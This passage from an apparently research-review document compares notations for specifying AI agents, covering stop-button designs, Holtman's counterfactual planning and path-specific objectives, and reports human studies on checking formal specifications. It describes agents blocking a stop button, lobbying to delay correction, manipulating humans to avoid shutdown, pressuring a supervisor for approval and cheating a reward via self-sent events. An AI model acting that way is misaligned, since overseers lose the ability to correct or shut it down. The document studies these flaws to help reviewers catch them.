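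Carey and Everitt use the same diagram for utility indifference and causal indifference, even though the first makes a factory robot work fast and the second makes it work carefully, so a reviewer needs the formula to tell them apart. *Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) points out that a twin graph shows where one variable depends on another but leaves implicit that the same mechanisms operate in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

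Two nodes in a twin graph can also stand for the same thing. Suppose older machines have more faults, and faults reduce output. A fault happens before anyone presses the button, so changing the signal can't change the fault. Once a reviewer knows whether a fault occurred, the machine's age adds no information about output in the altered world. But the twin graph has two fault nodes, and the d-separation rule treats the starred one as unknown, so the path from age through that node to output looks open. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) gives an abstract example with this structure, and *Teleporter Theory* (2024) reports a similar failure. These errors are false alarms, since the graph suggests a dependence that doesn't exist. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a procedure for merging the duplicates.

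Twin graphs are also limited to two worlds. *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) describes networks for any number of worlds, but each world adds another copy of the variables for a reviewer to read.

The most serious risk for a stop button is that the design may reward the agent according to the starred (counterfactual) button and ignore the real one. Everitt and colleagues use a twin graph for an agent that follows the reward function its user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. This design removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function, but the agent may ignore a real update that the user would not have made in the counterfactual world. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise warn that scoring by a default policy is not useful when people need actual control over the agent.

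### Holtman's two diagrams

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, uses two diagrams and a short definition that connects them. The *learning world diagram* shows the agent in its real surroundings, with a growing record of what it has observed. For the stop-button agent, it also has a node for the operating mode, *go* or *stop*. The *planning world diagram* shows the future that the agent simulates at each step. It starts from the current state s and predicts what follows with a function L, which the agent has learned from its record. It contains the reward nodes but no operating mode. The definition then reads:

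action = π*(s) if the mode is *go*, and no action if the mode is *stop*,

where π* is the best policy in the planning world. In the learning world, the mode changes to *stop* when someone presses the button. It also changes after a time limit, or if the agent's expected planning-world reward exceeds a cap, which could indicate a sudden increase in its power.

In the planning world, the agent keeps working even if people press the button. The factory robot would therefore compare the figures in the do(H = go) column, and would work carefully and not block the button. To see this, the reader has to notice that the planning diagram has no operating mode and that the robot carries out its planning-world choice in the real world.

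Reviewers could miss an error in L, because the diagram shows L only as a label. In Holtman's example, an agent that wants paperclips considers threatening people until they help make some. If L predicts people's behaviour accurately, the people in the planning world still react as if the button works. Threats may then succeed more often if the agent blocks the button first, so the agent still has an indirect incentive to block it.

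In a similar case from Holtman's 2020 simulations, an agent builds petrol cars, and people can use an input terminal to switch it to electric ones. The agent can delay the switch by lobbying. In its simulated future, the terminal has no effect, so people eventually sabotage the petrol-car machinery, and lobbying can postpone the sabotage. Holtman tried eleven levels of lobbying power, measured as the delay per lobbying action. The agent lobbied in the real world at the five levels from 0.4 to 0.8 time steps, but not at weaker or stronger ones. According to Holtman, an agent in the two-diagram notation behaves exactly the same way. Its planning diagram has no path from the agent's actions through later terminal signals to the reward, so a reviewer who only looks for such paths would miss the lobbying.

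Holtman gives two main reasons for the notation. The first is that natural language can't accurately express the self-reference and indirect representation inside a learning agent. The agent's choices, for example, depend on a model that it learned partly from records of its own earlier choices. Second, Holtman argues that policy discussions go faster and produce fairer results when more of the people involved can understand a proposal, although he accepts that his notation is still too mathematical for some of them.

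Holtman avoids do-notation because he considers it poorly suited to the complex counterfactual worlds he wants to define. A planning world may use a learned prediction function, leave out nodes and reroute arrows, which is more than fixing a variable's value. He also finds Pearl's standard book, *Causality*, not very accessible to a general technical audience. Pearl mostly uses causal models as theories about the world, so an observation that conflicts with a model counts against the model. Holtman uses them as specifications, so a conflicting observation means that the system is misbehaving.

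Holtman argues that his notation is more readable, but he does not test it on readers. His best evidence comes from describing the agent with the input terminal in two ways. His 2020 description added a complex balancing term to the agent's reward and needed dense proofs to establish its safety properties. He considers the same properties directly visible in the two diagrams. He also tried and abandoned several other notations, but says he chose this one mostly because it could describe many other safety mechanisms. Reader complaints about the alternatives are anecdotal. For instance, the blog post *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* calls the notation of Soares and colleagues clunky and says it makes some fairly simple results less intuitive.

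### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues base path-specific objectives, which reward only effects along chosen causal paths, on the definition of path-specific effects by Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. For the factory robot, the designer would exclude the path through the button signal as follows:

1. Choose a default action, d.
2. Work out what the signal would have been under the default, H_d.
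3. Score each possible action a by the output it would produce with that signal, R_{a,H_d}.

This mixes two worlds, since the robot takes action a but receives the signal that d would have produced. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes such expressions as combining two possibly incompatible interventions. The choice of default can matter a great deal:

| Option | Score if the default is careful | Score if the default is fast |
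| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 3 | **2.5** |
| Careful | **3.5** | 1.75 |
| Careful, button blocked | 3 | 1.5 |

Neither default rewards the robot for blocking the button. But if the default is to work fast, careful work also scores zero on every shift when fast work would have caused a fault and led to a press, so the robot prefers to work fast. A reviewer who only checked that the objective excluded the path through the button would miss this.

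Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a trustworthy policy. If nobody can simulate that policy well enough, they suggest using a rule for how the protected variable normally changes, or holding the variable at its current value. With any of these methods, the reviewer has to check that the estimate doesn't depend on anything the agent's action affects, since such a dependence would bring the incentive back. Without further assumptions, experiments can't determine these scores for tasks longer than one step, so checking them may require a simulator.

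The reviewer also has to judge which variables need protection and whether side effects on them could do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of variables a complicated ethical decision. In one of their examples, an agent can reach an ice cream quickly by pushing a person into a river. With a path-specific objective, the agent takes the long way round, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. But if a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent then takes the short route.

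In a simulation of a recommender system, path-specific objectives reduced the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift remained as a side effect. Drift occurred even with random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

The same problem can affect a stop button. Causal indifference is a path-specific objective that excludes the agent's influence on the shutdown signal. Carey and Everitt describe a case where manipulating the human raises the agent's reward even when the signal is fixed. Under both causal and utility indifference, the agent then chooses to manipulate. The human sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they want, and their average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

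### What each notation can state

| Notation | Counterfactuals it can state | What it leaves implicit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do-notation | What would happen if someone fixed a variable, such as the button signal | The causal graph and the mechanisms that stay the same |
| Subscripts | Statements that combine actual and altered worlds, including nested changes | The graph, and which of several conventions the author uses |
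| Twin graph | How an actual and an altered world are linked, and which of them determines the reward | The formulas, the identity of mechanisms across worlds, and which duplicate nodes are the same variable |
| Learning and planning world diagrams | How the world in which the agent plans differs from the one in which it acts, including changes to several nodes and arrows | What the learned model predicts, especially how people react in the planning world |
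| Path-specific objective | What an action would achieve if protected variables behaved as they would under a default | Whether the default is suitable, the estimates are accurate and the side effects are harmless |

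## Experiments on checking agent specifications written in logic

Nobody appears to have tested the counterfactual notations on readers, but several studies have tested temporal logic. In two experiments, participants read a specification and judged whether an agent that obeyed it could still lose a game, a task close to reviewing an agent design. Other studies tested narrower skills, such as translating a formula into English.

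### Two formulas and a flaw

The main operators of temporal logic are G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). In *signal temporal logic*, formulas can also contain measurements and time limits.

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left cell of a grid, (0, 0), and has 30 steps to reach the cell (4, 0). It loses if it comes within one space of an opponent who stands still at (2, 2). A designer writes two formulas that the agent must obey:

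- F_[0,30](x = 4 ∧ y = 0): at some time in the first 30 steps, the agent is in the goal cell.
- G_[0,30](y ≤ 1): at every time in the first 30 steps, the agent is in one of the bottom two rows.

The agent wins by taking the shortest route, along the bottom row. However, the second formula also allows the row above, which passes right next to the opponent, so the specification permits a loss. Changing y ≤ 1 to y ≤ 0 would fix this.

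This can also be a flaw in the agent's reward. If a trainer gives the agent a reward of 1 for any route that obeys both formulas, and 0 otherwise, the winning and losing routes tie for the best score. That reward is misspecified by Mechergui and Sreedharan's definition, because at least one optimal policy breaks an expectation. Most reward functions are not all-or-nothing, so a reviewer also has to work out whether the losing route scores higher than the winning one, which neither experiment asked anyone to do.

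### Judging capture-the-flag specifications

In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, a blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents that never moved. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 pairs of a starting map and a specification, drawn at random from a pool of 60. They had three possible answers:

- The specification is valid, so every plan that obeys it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can obey it.
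- It is invalid because a plan can obey it and still lose.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as text with English words in place of the symbols and the nested parts indented, and some as decision trees. Before the test, they learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned a bonus for each correct answer.

Participants' scores averaged 13.6 out of 30 (45%), with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would average 33%, and answering "valid" every time would average 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

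The format had no detectable effect on accuracy. Participants made 1,860 judgements, so if these were split roughly equally between the formats, a ten-point gap between two formats would probably have been detectable, but a gap of three or four points might not have been. Participants tended to prefer the text, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant, but they were not measurably better at judging it. Since the text version had no symbols, unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole reason for the low scores.

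Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about invalid ones, which allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues attribute this to *affirmation bias*, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. Overall accuracy was 45%, so participants must have been right about fewer than about 40% of the invalid specifications.

That figure probably somewhat understates how often people rejected flawed specifications for any reason, because it counts only correct classifications. A participant who rejected a losing specification on the grounds that no plan could obey it got no credit, although that rejection would have stopped the design in a real review.

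### Why one winning plan is not enough

Siu and colleagues suggest that participants were *satisficing*, or settling for the first answer that seemed good enough. Participants may have stopped looking once they found one plan that obeyed the specification and won.

A winning plan proves very little. A specification is valid if it permits at least one plan and

for every plan p: if p obeys the specification, then p wins.

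Finding one winning plan shows that the specification can be obeyed, which rules out the "no plan" answer, but a losing plan may still exist. In the grid example, a reader who traces the shortest route has found a winning plan but learned nothing about the row above. Finding a single losing plan, however, is enough to settle the question.

The search for a losing plan is also harder to finish. If the specification is valid, no such plan exists, and the reader can confirm this only by ruling out every plan or finding a general argument. A reader who gives up early can't tell whether the specification is valid or has a flaw they haven't found. Siu and colleagues also cite older psychological research in which people took longer to process negative information than positive information.

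The experiment didn't record which plans participants considered, so satisficing is a plausible explanation but wasn't observed. It fits the direction of the errors, and it suggests instructing reviewers to try to make the agent lose. One participant in the second experiment did this without prompting, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the robot couldn't get tagged, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

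### Asking readers to draw routes

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they had to work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid. The game was similar, with an agent that had 30 steps to reach a goal without coming next to an opponent. The specifications were longer than in the first experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49, and used words such as "always" and "eventually" in place of the operators.

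One group gave only its answers, while the other two had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software checked each route against the specification and rejected the 108 of 506 that broke it.

| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
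| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent but brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

The groups were too small to rule out a useful gain. Each group had 13 to 15 members after eight people who had given up on the task were excluded. A rough calculation from the reported spreads puts the effect of drawing routes with feedback between a loss of 6 points and a gain of 16. The scoring may also have lowered the feedback group's scores by a few points. Its members could give up on a question after three failed routes and guess, and Hurley and colleagues counted all of these guesses as wrong.

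Drawing routes may have focused participants on a narrow set of possibilities, as Hurley and colleagues also suggest. Three winning routes are only slightly better evidence of validity than one, especially if they are variations on the same idea. In the grid example, an agent could take the bottom row immediately, after waiting one step, or after waiting two. A participant who drew those three routes would have met the requirement for answering "valid" without testing the row above.

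The affirmation bias did not clearly recur. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether participants judged it correctly. There are several possible reasons:

- The second experiment had only about 430 judgements after the exclusions, so it could have missed a bias that the first was large enough to detect.
- With two answers, people who rejected a flawed specification for the wrong reason still got credit.
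- In two of the three groups, "valid" took more work than "invalid", since it required three routes instead of one. This may have offset a tendency to approve.

One experiment therefore gives strong evidence of the bias, but its successor gives little. In both experiments, people who read these specifications by hand made too many mistakes for anyone to rely on their verdicts alone.

### Experts and their confidence

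Siu and colleagues recruited some participants from research groups in *formal methods*, the field that uses mathematical logic to specify and check systems. Participants who knew more about formal methods scored higher, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation 0.28). Hurley and colleagues found no significant relationship, though only seven of their participants rated their familiarity with the field above 3 out of 5.

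Most worryingly, the 13 people in the first experiment who counted as familiar with formal methods were very confident in their answers, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong ones. The less familiar participants were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be of practical use. Participants rated their own familiarity, but the researchers lowered some ratings after reading participants' explanations, because a few people had taken everyday arithmetic to be formal logic.

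Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest difference. But if the result holds for reviewers of agent designs, a team could not use experts' stated confidence to decide which approvals to double-check.

Siu and colleagues argue that the field has been overconfident. They searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency, and found 25 that claimed formal specifications help people understand a system. Three cited social-science research in support, but none of the 25 built that research into its method or tested the claim on people other than its authors.

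One formula quoted from this literature is short enough to put into words. If z stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491, then the speed v_y must stay at 3.31 or more between times 473 and 490. Otherwise, y must fall below 10.54 at some point between times 473 and 491. Every part of the formula has an exact meaning, but it is hard to picture which movements it forbids.

### Misreading the operators

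A reviewer must understand the formula before they can find the losing plan. Greenman and colleagues studied how people understand formulas in linear temporal logic, which has the operators G, F, X and U but no measurements or time limits. Over two years, they ran four rounds of surveys with students on a logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. They used the first round to find promising questions. In the later rounds, participants decided whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula, translated formulas into English and wrote formulas for English sentences.

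Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with new groups in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. One group consisted mostly of attendees at a research symposium on temporal logic for AI. The researchers also asked about a version of the logic for finite sequences, which has some pitfalls of its own.

| Group | Wrong when matching sequences to formulas | Wrong when putting formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
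| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 57 logic students | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 14% | 24% | 47% |
| 24 students on an embedded systems course | 20% | 39% | 63% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 8% | 20% | 34% |

For the first three groups, the matching column counts only errors the researchers could link to a misconception. The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. But in every row, matching was the easiest task and writing was the hardest.

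Reviewers mostly need to read formulas, which is less error-prone than writing them. Even so, researchers in the field misread about one formula in seven, and these formulas were much shorter than a real specification. The higher error rates in the last column apply to reviewers who write the intended behaviour as a formula to check a design against it.

Some of the common mistakes would matter a great deal in an agent's specification.

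When people wrote formulas in the 2022 study, their most common error was leaving out the operator G, which means "always". The formula G(press → F off) means that whenever someone presses the stop button, the agent is off then or later. Without the G, the formula covers only a press at the first step, so an agent that ignored every later press would still satisfy it.

The formula `idle U approved` requires the agent to stay idle until someone approves its plan, and it also requires the approval to come eventually. Many people miss the second requirement and read U as a weak "until". About half of the 57 students made this mistake, as did nine of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers. The mistake could hide an incentive flaw. If the agent earns its reward by making the formula true, waiting forever earns nothing, so the agent gains by getting someone to approve. A reader who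 thinks waiting is enough would see no reason for the agent to pressure its supervisor.

To specify that an agent makes exactly one payment, a designer might write F(pay ∧ X(G(¬pay))), which means that the agent pays at some point and never pays again. This is also true of an agent that makes fifty payments and then stops, because no payment follows the last one. A correct version is ¬pay U (pay ∧ X(G(¬pay))), which also rules out earlier payments. In the later study, 14 people made the equivalent mistake about a red light. Greenman and colleagues had already found it among researchers and in a published robotics paper.

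Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 answers on matching sequences to formulas and found that people had more trouble when the sequence broke the formula. In one round, people were not significantly more often right than wrong on such items. This pattern may come partly from misreading "until", which teaching could correct, rather than from an affirmation bias, a general readiness to say yes. Reading "until" in the weak sense was the most common error on the matching questions, and it leads people to accept some sequences that break the formula.

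*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor that tries to identify what learners misunderstand. The tutor generates a formula and then alters it according to known misconceptions, for example by deleting a G. The altered formulas become the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, so each mistake suggests a particular misconception. The tutor uses these mistakes to choose later questions, and after five mistakes it also explains the learner's most likely misconception.

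By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly. The missing "always" was again the most common problem. These figures don't measure whether the tutor improved people's understanding. The tutor's method of altering formulas could also provide realistic seeded flaws for a study of reviewers.

### Reasoning errors in Z

People who understand the symbols can still reason badly about them. In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and Martin Loomes tested computer scientists trained in Z, a language that describes software with sets and logic. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, these readers often replaced logical reasoning with shortcuts from everyday language. One was *matching bias*, the tendency to treat a case as relevant because it contains the same words as the rule. Given the rule "if the door is open, the alarm sounds", they might check open doors and sounding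 alarms but overlook a silent alarm, which breaks the rule if the door is open.

Specifications about familiar things made the problem worse, because readers relied on what they already knew instead of what the specification stated. This could easily happen with agent designs, where a variable may have a reassuring name such as "user satisfaction" or "approved". Years of experience with formal methods best predicted accuracy. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

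A later study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer was more encouraging. Students on a specification course were right 89% of the time about Z's symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues point out that scores were highest for recognising symbols and fell as the questions required more reasoning. Both sets of findings still suggest that people learn to read the notation before they learn to reason with it.

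### Checking a restatement or an example

Language models can now translate ordinary English into temporal logic, but people still have to check the result. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this checking as a central difficulty for non-experts, who can't easily tell whether a correctly formed formula means what they intended. It discusses short explanations and timeline drawings as aids.

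In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) hide the formula altogether. A model translates the user's request into signal temporal logic, and a separate step restates the formula in English without access to the request. In one example, the user asked for a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. The first formula used F ("eventually") instead of G ("always"), and the mistake was obvious from the restatement, which had the blind closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds".

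Users tried the system with 40 requirements and seven language models, and accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions. The trial didn't count how often they accepted a wrong formula, so this figure is not a detection rate. In a separate audit, experts confirmed 629 of 634 formulas that software, rather than users, had accepted.

To use the restatements in this system, Ye and Yin's users only had to decide whether two English sentences meant the same thing. Participants in Siu and colleagues' capture-the-flag experiment had to work out what would happen if an agent followed the rules. A clear restatement can reveal that the designer wrote "eventually" instead of "always", but even a perfect restatement of the rule "stay in the bottom two rows" would not reveal that an opponent is standing next to the second row.

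Ye and Yin also simulated a careless reviewer by making the software accept 10% of wrong formulas. With one mid-sized model, the share of requests that ended in acceptance rose to 92%, but the share that ended in a correct formula fell from 76% to 62.5%. Repeated review can magnify even a small affirmation bias because each revision gives the reviewer another chance to accept a mistake. A reviewer with a 10% chance of missing each error will accept one of five wrong versions in a row about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). With the strongest model, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, the share of correct formulas fell by only about two percentage points.

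Another approach is to have people judge behaviour instead of rules. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) describe software that finds two formulas consistent with the user's answers so far and shows the user an example that obeys only one of them. For a delivery robot, the example might be two pickups followed by one delivery. If the user rejects it, the software drops every formula that allows it. In tests with a simulated user who never made a mistake, the software found the right formula after an average of about 16 examples. One wrong answer from a real person could eliminate the right formula.

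### Novices, short training and toy games

Most participants in the two game experiments were members of the public, whereas reviewers at AI laboratories usually have technical training. The accuracy figures are therefore probably too low for such reviewers, though it is hard to say by how much. Researchers made fewer errors than students in the 2022 study, and years of experience helped readers of Z. But familiarity with formal methods was only weakly related to accuracy in the capture-the-flag game. Knowledge of the system under review might help more, and every participant was new to these games.

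The training was also short. Hurley and colleagues acknowledge that one session may not be enough, since much of the evidence that working through examples helps students comes from courses lasting a semester or more. Good teaching can help students understand short formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues report that computer science students in one course devoted to this kind of logic answered 92% of the standard questions on such formulas correctly. But nobody has shown that similar teaching helps people find the losing plan.

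Real reviews are harder than the games in some ways and easier in others. A real agent has far more possible behaviours than a piece on a small grid, and its designers may not have a definition of failure as clear as losing a game. But a real reviewer can take hours over one design, consult colleagues and run simulations or automatic searches for counterexamples. Mistakes in real reviews also have worse consequences than losing a small bonus, which could make reviewers more careful or just more cautious.

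It is also uncertain how far the results apply to causal influence diagrams. To approve a diagram, a reviewer has to confirm that no harmful path exists, which is like confirming that no losing plan exists. But a diagram may have only a dozen arrows, and the reviewer can follow a fixed procedure for tracing them, while the participants in the games had no procedure certain to find a losing plan. Satisficing may therefore be less of a problem with diagrams, at least for reviewers who finish the procedure.

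Neither game experiment compared logic with the ordinary prose designers might otherwise write. The text format was a word-for-word version of the formulas, so it kept their structure and precision. The low scores count against the claim that people can validate a specification simply because it is in logic, but a loosely worded design document might have led to even more mistakes.

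## Experiments comparing text, tables and diagrams

Researchers have often compared prose, tables and diagrams, but mostly on ordinary software and security documents. They usually asked readers what a document states, which is easier than asking what is wrong with it. Suppose an agent's design contains this shutdown rule:

*The agent stops if someone presses the button, or if the time limit has passed and no task is running.*

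In logic, the rule is: stop = pressed ∨ (limit ∧ ¬running). It can also be an AND/OR table, a format from aerospace software:

| Condition | Case 1 | Case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone has pressed the button | T | · |
| The time limit has passed | · | T |
| A task is running | · | F |

The agent stops if the facts match every entry in at least one column. A dot means that the condition doesn't matter.

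An experiment can measure comprehension, the flaws people find or the notation they prefer, and a good result on one of these is weak evidence about the other two. For example, experimenters might test comprehension by asking whether the agent stops if time runs out during a task. A reader can correctly answer no from the text, table or diagram without noticing that an agent rewarded for as long as it runs gains by always keeping a task going.

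### What theories of notation predict

*On the Use of Visualization in Formal Requirements Specification*, by Dulac, Viguier and colleagues, credits Larkin and Simon with pioneering research on how diagrams affect thinking. In 1987, Larkin and Simon argued that a diagram can reduce searching by putting facts that people use together in the same place. For example, a diagram can use an arrow to join two related conditions that may be pages apart in a written specification. If this is the main benefit, people should find connected facts faster in a diagram than in text with the same content, at least when the layout suits the question.

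Vessey's theory of *cognitive fit* (1991) holds that people solve problems better when the format matches the task. Under this theory, tables should work better than graphs or diagrams for looking up single values, but worse for seeing how things relate.

Thomas Green's *cognitive dimensions* are terms for describing trade-offs between notations. One is hidden dependencies, meaning links between parts of a document that a reader can't see from either part. Readers will probably make more mistakes with a notation that hides such links, even if it makes the document shorter.

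In 2009 Daniel Moody proposed principles for visual notations, including that symbols should be easy to tell apart and should suggest what they mean. By these principles, a diagram with a different icon for each kind of thing should be easier to read than one made of identical boxes. Moody also recommended adding text to symbols, so an experiment that replaces icons with written labels tests whether icons or labels matter more.

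### State machines for aircraft software

In *Investigating the Readability of State-Based Formal Requirements Specification Languages*, Zimmerman, Lundqvist and Leveson (2002) tested 12 graduate students, half from computer science and half from aeronautics. The students read descriptions of aerospace systems as *state machines*, which list the states a system can be in and the conditions for moving between them. For each of six features, they saw versions that differed only in that feature. They had to find and explain parts of the specification, predict the system's behaviour and make changes, and then rank the versions. The experiment did not measure whether anyone found a flaw.

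| Feature | Performance | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall structure as a diagram, table or text | Good throughout. Aeronautics students made no mistakes with tables, where computer scientists made most of theirs | 11 of 12 found the table or the diagram most readable |
| Conditions as text, logic, logic gates or AND/OR tables | Good throughout, but four students made mistakes when editing the logic | 9 found tables most readable, and 7 found logic least readable |
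| Macros (named blocks of logic defined elsewhere) | Inconclusive | 5 found macros more readable, and 11 found them easier to edit |
| Internal broadcast events | 11 failed to edit this version correctly | 7 found events more readable, but 10 found the version without them easier to edit |
| Hierarchies (groups of states) | Half made reading errors that they didn't make with the ungrouped version | All 12 found hierarchies easier to read |
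| Transitions grouped by starting state or by destination | No apparent effect | 7 found the two interchangeable |

The mistakes in the logic version were mostly mismatched brackets, which are less of a problem for a reviewer than for someone writing a specification. The evidence that tables are easier to read than logic comes mainly from the rankings, since the students answered most questions correctly in every format.

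The results for events and hierarchies fit the prediction about hidden dependencies. An *internal broadcast event* is a signal that one part of a state machine sends to trigger changes in others. Before the experiment, members of the group had helped specify TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. In their experience, broadcast events caused most of the errors found in that specification, and reviewers disagreed about what the events did. This is a recollection, not an experimental result, and the group had already left broadcast events out of a language of its own. Still, 11 failures out of 12 is striking, even in such a small experiment.

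An agent design could easily contain the same trap. Suppose the scoring program issues a reward whenever it receives a "task complete" event. To judge whether the agent can cheat, a reviewer has to find every component that can send this event, and the agent may be one of them. A causal influence diagram would show the link from the agent to the event as an arrow, but only if whoever drew the diagram had noticed that link.

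In a hierarchy, an arrow that leaves a group applies to every state in the group. For example, one arrow from the group "active" to "stopped" can replace separate arrows from "planning", "acting" and "reporting". This saves space, but the reader has to remember that the arrow also applies to "reporting". Zimmerman and colleagues still consider hierarchies essential for large systems, and conclude that designers need to define the meaning of hierarchies carefully.

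### Ready-made patterns, sequence diagrams and prose

In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) compared three written languages in an experiment with 215 students and analysed data from 207 of them. Each student used one language to write rules for bank loans, hospital treatment and building work. The languages were linear temporal logic; an event processing language, in which queries change a rule's status when certain events occur; and *property specification patterns*, which are ready-made phrases such as "a precedes b" and "a leads-to b".

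Three graders scored how well each answer captured the intended meaning:

| Average score for meaning | Temporal logic | Event processing language | Patterns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |

Participants scored worst with temporal logic at both levels, and the difference was also large among those with at least a year's experience in industry. These scores are for writing, but Czepa and colleagues report similar results from two earlier experiments on reading, with 216 participants. In those experiments, participants saw a rule and a sequence of events and judged whether a given verdict on the rule was correct. They did best with patterns and worst with temporal logic.

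In the capture-the-flag experiment, by contrast, replacing logical symbols with words made no detectable difference, possibly because the game's text version translated operators one at a time, while a pattern replaces a whole combination of them. The tasks also differed, since players had to search for a losing plan, not just check one sequence of events. Patterns may therefore prevent misreadings without making that search easier.

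*Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements* (Liebel and Tichy, 2015) found no significant difference in comprehension between sequence diagrams, which show messages between components in order, and timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. In the experiment, 22 students answered comprehension questions about two requirements, some using sequence diagrams and others using timed automata. Students with sequence diagrams completed more answers in the time allowed. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in comprehension.

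In *Empirical Comparison of Comprehensibility of Requirement Specification Techniques*, Hnatkowska and Grzegorczyn (2012) tested diagrams against prose. Their 36 students answered ten questions about a register of debtors. One group read two pages of ordinary prose. The second read use cases, which describe each function step by step under fixed headings. The third read activity diagrams, which are similar to flowcharts.

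| Notation | Correct answers out of 10 | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prose | 8.6 | 18 minutes |
| Use cases | 7.8 | 32 minutes |
| Activity diagrams | 9.2 | 23 minutes |

The diagrams' advantage over use cases was statistically significant, but their advantage over prose was not. Readers of prose were also faster than readers of diagrams, contrary to the prediction that diagrams reduce searching. Length probably explains much of the poor result for use cases, which had about twice as many words as the prose and spread some business rules over several places. The students also chose their groups according to what they felt competent in, so differences between the groups may reflect the students as well as the notations.

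### Risk tables and risk diagrams

The best evidence on tables and diagrams comes from security. A risk assessment records who might attack a system, which weaknesses they could use, what would happen and what could prevent it. Industry standards mostly present this in tables, while academic methods mostly use diagrams.

*Model Comprehension for Security Risk Assessment* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2017) compared a table with a diagram in CORAS, a language that marks each kind of item with an icon. Two studies, with 69 and 83 participants, nearly all students or recent graduates, used realistic assessments of a healthcare network and online banking. For most questions, participants had to list items, such as every asset that a particular attacker could harm.

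The researchers scored the answers by *recall*, the share of correct items that a participant listed, and *precision*, the share of listed items that were correct. If five assets are at risk and a participant lists three of them plus one that is safe, recall is 60% and precision is 75%.

| Study | Recall, table | Recall, diagram | Precision, table | Precision, diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
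| 69 participants | 89% | 73% | 86% | 80% |
| 83 participants | 88% | 68% | 92% | 82% |

Recall matters more to a reviewer looking for flaws, and it was the measure on which the diagram did worse than the table. People using the diagram missed about one in five of the items they would have found with the table.

This result counts against the simple version of cognitive fit, which predicts that diagrams would work better because the questions were about relationships. It also surprised the researchers, some of whom had invented a well-known graphical method for security requirements. Labunets and colleagues suggest that a table row also shows a relationship. Each row in their tables gave a complete route from attacker to damage, so readers could find the attacker's name and read across. In the diagram, the first consequence was just as easy to find, but finding the second meant going back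 to a fork and following another branch.

That explanation came after the results. Labunets and colleagues propose testing it with harder questions, which should eventually favour diagrams if it is right. Among the questions they tried, tables also did better on the complex ones, although by a smaller margin in the first study.

The tables may also have had an unfair advantage. The questions used terms such as "threat" and "vulnerability", which appeared as column headings in the table but only as icons in the diagram. Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi (2017), in *Graphical vs. Tabular Notations for Risk Models*, therefore added a third version, which replaced the icons with plain boxes and wrote the type of item in each box. They randomly assigned 61 professionals with an average of nine years' experience to the three versions:

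| Version | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table | 92% | 92% |
| Diagram with written labels | 77% | 83% |
| Diagram with icons | 62% | 68% |

Labels seem to have closed about half of the gap. Moody's preference for distinctive symbols would suggest the opposite, though the result fits the advice to add text. The evidence for labels over icons is weaker than the averages imply, because the difference in recall was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers also had to discard five of the 12 questions because the versions for diagram readers used the table's terms. That mistake may have confused those readers on other questions too. The table's lead over the icon diagram was much clearer.

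Computer searches don't explain the result. About 70% of the people with tables searched the file, but so did 70% of those with icon diagrams.

To look for incentive flaws, a reviewer also has to list everything on a route from the agent's decision to its reward. It might therefore help to have software turn a causal influence diagram into a table with one row per route. For the recommender scored on clicks, the table would be:

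| Agent's choice | Passes through | Reward |
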